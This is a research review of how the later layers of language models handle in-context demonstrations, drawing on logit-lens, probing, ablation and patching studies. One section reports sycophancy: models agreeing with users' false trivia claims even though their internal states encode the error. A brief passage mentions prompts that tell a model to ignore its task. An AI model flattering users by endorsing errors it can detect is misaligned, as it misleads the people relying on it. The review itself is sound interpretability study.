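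Yan and colleagues conclude that task information "likely persists" in the last layers in a form suited to predicting the next token. They tentatively suggest that the mid-depth peak occurs because early layers gather statistics from the context, middle layers hold the completed summary, and late layers re-encode it for the prediction. It is still an open question how the late layers do this.

### What similarity between neighbouring layers misses

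Belrose and colleagues compared how hidden states vary at different layers and found that representations often drift gradually. A simple measure of this drift is the cosine between the states before and after each layer. Csordás and colleagues found that these cosines were very high in Llama 3.1 70B, often close to 1. But small changes can add up. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a turn of about 8 degrees, and eleven such turns in the same direction make the final state almost perpendicular to the first. A layer can also delete the class completely while the old and new states keep a cosine of 0.995, as in the review example.

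A sparse autoencoder can show changes in smaller components of the hidden states. It is a network trained to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers usually train one for each layer, which makes it hard to match latents across layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single autoencoder on the states from all layers of a model. In their main experiments, they used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and rebuilt each state from 32 latents.

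For a single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, although over ten million tokens individual latents were active at many different layers. The researchers had expected a latent to become active at one layer and stay active in later ones, because information persists in the residual stream by default. They measured how widely a latent's activity was spread across layers as the variance of the layer number, weighted by how active the latent was. A latent active only at layer 10 has a variance of 0, and one equally active at layers 10 and 12 has a variance of 1. The variance was about a hundred times larger across all tokens than for a single token.

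So the components of a token's state can change quickly with depth even when its states in neighbouring layers look alike. The affine drift that the tuned lens corrects does not seem to explain this, because applying tuned-lens corrections before the autoencoder made little difference.

When a latent becomes inactive, though, the information it represents has not necessarily been erased. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest latents, so a latent can drop out because others grow, even if its own component of the hidden state is unchanged. The autoencoder also fails to capture between 8% and 11% of the variance in the Pythia models' hidden states and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B's. Lawson and colleagues found that latents stayed active over more layers in larger models, so the rapid turnover may be less pronounced in today's much larger ones.

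Drift can also be measured in just the directions that matter for the prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) did this in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a tuned lens for each layer and found the directions in which the lens's learned matrix corrects the state most strongly. They then measured how much these directions overlap between neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

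The overlap rose over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. Lombardo and colleagues interpret these as three phases. In the first, the model adds several candidates for the next token to the state, which spreads over more directions. In the middle phase, one candidate gradually becomes stronger relative to the others while the number of directions stays about the same. In the last phase, large updates in a few directions turn the leading candidate into a form that the output matrix can decode. The middle phase lengthens with model depth much more than the other two do.

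These large final updates don't contradict the finding that late updates are smaller in Llama, because the last few layers were an exception there too. Lombardo and colleagues found that updates were nearly at right angles to the state at all depths, and least so in the last phase. But they used the absolute value of the cosine, which can't show whether an update strengthens the state or cancels part of it.

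The fall in overlap near the output may also come partly from the method. The tuned lens needs a smaller correction in layers closer to the output, but the overlap measure ignores its size. When the correction is very small, its strongest directions may depend on chance details of the lens's training.

Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene in the models, so their account of what each phase does is based on correlations. Their lens is also trained to reproduce the model's final output, so the three phases describe how the predicted token forms. Information about a demonstration's class could persist or disappear in any phase without changing the overlap, as long as the output did not depend on that information.

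## Cases where later layers replace a correct answer

Accuracy can also fall in the later layers because copied information strongly affects the answer. If the demonstrations in a prompt have wrong labels, a model that follows them closely will answer wrongly, and it would do better if it lost the copied labels. *Overthinking the Truth* tested this by using the logit lens to read predictions from every layer. The middle layers often favored the right answer, and later layers replaced it with a wrong label from the demonstrations.

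### False demonstrations

The study covered eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama2-7B and four Pythia models. Its prompts came from 14 text-classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. One version of the prompts gave every demonstration its true label, while the other swapped the labels consistently, so that "Positive" followed every unfavourable review and "Negative" every favourable one. The researchers measured calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a constant preference among the labels.

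Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the labels were true. With false labels, it was almost the same through the early layers, then diverged within a few layers and fell. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama2-7B, they diverged somewhere between layers 13 and 17.

With 40 demonstrations, false labels lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with true labels. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and making half the labels false lowered it by 12. On tasks with more than two labels, 40 false demonstrations doubled how often the model chose the label they assigned to the query's class, so it was following the false labels and not simply making more errors.

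On a two-label task, a wrong answer is always the label that matches the false demonstrations. If a model gives the true label 40% of the time, it gives the demonstrated label 60% of the time. Accuracy measured against the demonstrated labels would therefore rise in the same layers where the published curve falls.

The strength of the effect varied between models. On 16 datasets, including two artificial ones, Llama2-7B did better on every dataset when the researchers cut it off after layer 19, and GPT-J did better on 15 when they cut it off after layer 16. For four of the other models, the chosen cut-off helped on only 11. The evidence for those four is weak, because a cut-off that was equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset would help on at least 11 about 10% of the time. The cut-offs also range from layer 5 in one model to layer 36 in another, so the researchers probably picked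 them after seeing the results. The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell with ten of 15 prompt formats.

The fall also remains under the tuned lens, as mentioned earlier, and Belrose and colleagues saw it there in further models such as BLOOM-560M.

*Overthinking the Truth* also mentions that accuracy tends to fall in the late layers when the demonstrations are correct. Stopping at the layer where the curves separate improved accuracy on most datasets. But the averages in its ablation experiments show little sign of such a fall. In GPT2-XL, accuracy with true labels was 54.2% for the full model and 53.7% without the late layers.

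### Heads that copy the wrong labels

To find out what causes the fall, the researchers set the output of late components to zero. "Late" means after layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL, after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J and after layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each figure.

| Model | Labels | Full model | No late attention heads | No late MLPs | No late layers |
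|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | False | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | True | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | False | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | True | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | True | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads raises accuracy with false labels by 10 points, about as much as removing the late layers altogether. Removing the late MLPs has almost no effect. The wrong answer therefore comes mainly from the information that attention brings to the last token. GPT2-XL shows a smaller gain of about 4 points. Removing the late heads does not improve accuracy in GPT-NeoX, so the evidence that late attention causes the errors comes largely from GPT-J.

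Even in GPT-J, the late heads account for less than half of the harm. Removing them narrows the gap between true and false labels from 28 points to 17. The rest of the harm must already be present by layer 16, shortly after the curves separate.

The researchers then looked for individual heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the query's own class. In an artificial task, the demonstrations might label the vegetables "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". When the query is "beet", a head of this kind attends to the word "sport" after each of those vegetables. The study scores every head as

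score = A(same class) − A(other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

Here A is the head's total attention to the labels that follow inputs of the given kind. If the classes are equally common, a head that attends equally to every label scores zero.

Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its 448 heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false labels by 39% on average over the 14 datasets, while accuracy with true labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely raised accuracy with false labels. The researchers chose the heads using only the artificial task, so this result does not come from searching for heads that worked on the test data. Removing the same heads also narrowed the gap by 31% when the false prompts had random labels and by 15% when half of the labels were false.

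These "false induction heads", as the study calls them, also push the output towards the labels they attend to. Applying the logit lens to their outputs gave the false label a logit 6.5 higher than the true one on average, compared with a difference of −0.04 for random sets of heads. This comparison shows that the heads push towards the false label, but 6.5 probably overstates how much a head adds to the real output, because normalising a single head's small contribution scales it up to the size of a whole hidden state.

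By definition, these heads find examples similar to the query and copy their labels, whether those labels are true or false. When the demonstrations are right, the heads promote the right label. They do much the same job as the readers that Gao and Gao traced in newer models. Removing them lowers accuracy only slightly when the labels are true, probably because the model can often rely on the meanings of familiar label words instead.

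An experiment with the labels "A" and "B" supports this explanation. With false demonstrations, the lens curve still fell in the later layers, but stopping early was never more accurate than guessing. The right answer in the middle layers thus seems to depend on what the label words mean, while the wrong answer comes from the demonstrations.

In GPT-J, removing the heads that carry the competing signal improves the answers, which is causal evidence that the signal interferes with them. The study did not include a trained probe to check whether the true class stays readable in the last layers, so some of that information could also be erased. The gap that remains after the ablation could come from other components or from side effects of setting a head's output to zero.

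The same pattern appeared in a preliminary test that did not rely on wrong labels. When prompts for GPT-NeoX began with an instruction to ignore the task and output "None", predictions from layer 20 were more accurate than the model's final predictions.

### Eight demonstrations with one label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in lens accuracy. Liu gave models eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". In the control prompts, half of the demonstrations were labeled "dog". In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, lens accuracy was close to 100% at layers 9–11 with both kinds of prompt, but with eight "cat" labels it dropped to 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and overrides it in the upper ones.

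However, accuracy also fell in the control, to 49%, so about half of the 100-point drop occurs without misleading labels. The repeated label could explain the remaining 49 points.

Liu's scoring leaves it uncertain whether the middle layers had a correct answer to begin with. Liu measured accuracy only on descriptions of dogs and counted an answer as right if "dog" was more probable than "cat". If the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" at layer 10 for every input, it would score 100% on 20 descriptions of dogs and 0% on 20 descriptions of cats. The study would include only the first result, which would look like a correct answer in the middle of the network. Belrose and colleagues showed that the lens often has a constant bias of this kind.

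The control's final accuracy of 49% is also what a model with no useful preference would average. In the main behavioural test, Llama-3.2-1B scored 51% on the control prompts, with a spread of 39 points either way. A spread this wide suggests that the order of the demonstrations often decided whether the model favoured "dog" or "cat".

Liu argues that the comparison is sound because both conditions use the same lens and target word. This supports the difference between the conditions in the upper layers, but not the claim that both encode the right answer at layers 9–11, because a constant preference for "dog" would also give 100% in both. Running the same lens on descriptions of cats would show whether the middle layers distinguish the animals, which they would if they also scored near 100% there.

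The results for final answers are more robust. On the animal task, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 12% when all the labels were the same, and between 51% and 86% with balanced labels. Reversing the roles of cats and dogs produced the same drop. Adding one correct demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but putting it at the start of the prompt had no effect.

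Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five meaningless words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models then gave these words 42–67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. In another test, the models had to choose among four animals. Without demonstrations, they ranked the right animal above the other three in at least 80% of cases, although its probability was at most about 0.2%. With eight demonstrations that all had the same wrong animal as their label, accuracy was 0%. The demonstrations therefore strongly affect which words the model makes likely answers, in addition to any effect on how it classifies the description.

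When every example has the label "cat", one can reasonably infer that the task is always to answer "cat". Liu accepts that the labels are strong evidence for such a task, but argues that such an inference would not first compute the right answer and then discard it. This objection is not convincing, because a network could assess the description in its middle layers and add the evidence from the demonstrations later. A prediction read out between these two steps would favour "dog" even if the final answer took both into account.

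### Patching in a balanced prompt

Liu's patching experiments show more directly that attention brings in the competing label. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention output at the last token in layers 7, 10 and 11 with the output from a prompt that had the same query but balanced labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced prompt's 0.443. Averaged over individual prompts, the patch recovered 98% of the difference, with a 95% interval of 84% to 112%. This set of layers ranked second of the 560 possible sets of three, and the average set recovered 18%.

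In Llama-3.2-1B, patching layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 together recovered 89%. Layers 7, 9 and 10 come before layer 11, where the lens still gave nearly perfect accuracy. So attention begins to bring in relevant information about the labels before lens accuracy falls.

A successful patch still doesn't prove that the correct answer was already in the hidden state. Half of the demonstrations in the balanced prompt have the label "dog", so the inserted attention output can carry a copy of that word. The patch removes output that favours "cat" but may also add output that favours "dog". Inserting attention output from a prompt without demonstrations would be a better test of whether the model can recover the answer once the misleading labels are gone.

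Patching four of Pythia-1B's 128 heads recovered 88% of the difference. But ablation gave a different result than it had in GPT-J. When Liu removed the heads with the largest direct contributions to "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the balanced prompts fell. Other heads can apparently supply the repeated label too. These results suggest that many components carry a competing signal. They don't show erasure, and the claim that a correct answer existed at layers 9–11 remains untested.

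### Trials sorted by the final answer

A user's mistaken claim can compete with what a model has learned, much as a false demonstration can. Pandey (2026) studied this in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using trivia questions in which the user proposes an answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, and asks whether it is correct. Agreeing with the user's error is called sycophancy.

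For three models, Pandey split the trials with wrong proposals into those where the model corrected the user and those where it agreed. Pandey then used the logit lens to measure the log-odds between the two possible answers at each layer. The table shows the difference between the two groups' average log-odds.

| Model | Layers | Largest difference | Layer of largest difference | Difference at the end |
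|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.1 | 19 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.6 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.9 |

Pandey interprets the first two results as later layers overriding a correct answer, and suggests that in the largest model this happens over many layers. Only Gemma's peak is clearly earlier than the last few layers, since Mistral's comes two layers before the end. The models also come from three families, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from other differences in design and training.

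The measure can't show an override because it gives only the difference between the two groups. Two invented cases both match Gemma's rounded differences of 20 and 9. Positive numbers mean the model favours correcting the user.

| Case | Layer 19, user corrected | Layer 19, model agreed | End, user corrected | End, model agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | 22 | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| Agreement throughout | 12 | −8 | 5 | −4 |

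Plotting the trials where the model finally agrees with the user separately from those where it corrects the user would show whether later layers replace a correct answer. If they do, layer 19 slightly favours correction even in the trials that end in agreement. If they don't, those trials favour agreement at both layer 19 and the later layer.

Pandey also shuffled the trials between the groups 1,000 times to see how large the difference would be by chance. The observed difference was significant at about half of Gemma's layers, three-quarters of Mistral's and a third of Llama's, so the lens can partly predict what the model will do. The shuffling test doesn't establish whether the decline after the peak is real, so the trajectories remain correlational evidence.

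Pandey's probes give better evidence that information about the user's mistake survives into late layers. Pandey trained them to separate wrong proposals from right ones at a layer 85% of the way through the network, then tested them on plain true and false statements. AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Gemma, the probe used layer 22, three layers after the peak in the lens measure, so a signal for falsehood is still present there. This counts against general erasure. The test did not separately examine the trials in which the model agreed with the user's mistake, so erasure in just those trials remains possible.

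### Counting letters

Sorting trials by their outcome causes a related problem in another study. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on how many times a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and models with two to nine billion parameters were correct only about a third of the time. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 answered "1" to nearly everything, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Instruction-tuned versions did little better.

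Linear probes could nevertheless decode the count at the last token of the word, with accuracy above 80% in most layers of every model on words not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Datta and colleagues infer that some information is lost between these two tokens. This does not require later layers to delete anything, since attention may copy the count incompletely.

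The probes may also overstate how much of the task the model has solved. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probe for "p" always counts "p" and could succeed if the hidden state merely contains the word's spelling. The model, however, has to determine from the prompt which letter to count and then select that letter's count. Training probes to count letters that the prompt does not mention would help test whether the state contains more than the spelling. If these probes did equally well, the state would contain the spelling but not necessarily the answer.

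To examine the later layers, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the right count from the probability of the model's final answer. The difference grew towards the final layer, and they describe this as active suppression of the right answer.

Choosing only prompts that the model answers wrongly makes it almost inevitable that the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers will grow. In early layers, the lens usually gives every number a very low probability, so the gap is small. At the end, the wrong answer must be more probable than the right one, or the prompt would not be in the sample. Suppose that the lens gives the wrong answer 2% and the right answer 1% in a middle layer, and that the final output gives them 60% and 30%. The gap has grown from 1 to 30 percentage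 points, but nothing has suppressed the right answer, because its probability increased thirtyfold and the wrong answer was twice as probable throughout.

In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues attribute about 9 points of the growing difference to the last layer's attention, 8 to its MLP and 4 to the MLP one layer below. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points, comes from the last MLP. These figures show where the output shifts towards the wrong answer, but not whether the right answer was ahead at an earlier layer.

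Activation patching offers some causal support. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers took the output of one late head from a prompt where the model favoured the right count and inserted it into a prompt with a different word or letter. This moved the output away from that count by 10–15% of the difference between the prompts, so the head seems to push the output away from the right answer. But the study's averages give more weight to larger effects. If the patch shifted the output by −15% on one prompt in ten and had no effect on the others, an ordinary average would be −1.5%, while the weighted average would be −15%.

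Datta and colleagues did not report how removing the components they consider suppressive affects accuracy. If Qwen's late layers only add a constant preference for "1", calibration should also recover many of the correct counts. If neither removal nor calibration helps, the more likely problem is that the right count never reached the last token in a usable form. The evidence so far supports incomplete copying between tokens and a late bias towards common answers. Interventions have tied only one head to suppression.

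### When suppression improves the answer

Some components that work against an answer make the model more accurate. Pandey looked for attention heads whose output changes most when a user's proposal is wrong, and then for heads that respond most to false statements on their own. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both. Silencing these 13 heads raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, so in this model they normally suppress the agreeable answer. Accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%.

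The same procedure had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B. This model agreed with every mistaken user in the test, and silencing its shared heads lowered its agreement rate by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on isolated statements was 50% before and after, which is no better than guessing, so the test can't show that its factual judgement was unaffected. Heads chosen by the same rule can evidently reduce agreement with errors in one model and increase it in another, so their role becomes clear only after an intervention.

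Pandey also removed individual MLPs from Qwen2.5-72B, which has 80 layers. Removing the MLP in layer 62, 74 or 78 shifted the output towards agreeing with the user by 2.2 to 4.7 logits, while removing the one in layer 70 shifted it the other way by 1.7. Some late components therefore push the output away from the user's error, and others push it towards the error. Stopping the model early would remove both kinds, so accuracy could rise or fall.

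Training can strengthen this kind of resistance. Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. It agreed with mistaken users in 3.5% of trials, versus 39% for the older model. Most of the top heads for the two tasks still overlapped. When Pandey deleted the direction that separates wrong proposals from right ones, agreement rose by 27 points in the newer model and by 10.5 in the older one. The newer model seems to rely more on information that both models encode.

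Opposing a copied label can also be useful. Liu found that one demonstration just before the query could outweigh seven others, and the heads in Gao and Gao's study that oppose the latest label reduce this dependence on order. In *Overthinking the Truth*, late MLPs contributed little to the errors that false labels caused, but removing them from GPT-NeoX lowered accuracy with true labels by almost five points.

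Whether late copying helps depends on how well the model could do the task without the demonstrations. For film reviews with familiar labels, an earlier layer may already favour the right word, so copying a false label can only do harm. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the model can get the right answer only from the demonstrations, so it would have to guess if it did not copy from them.
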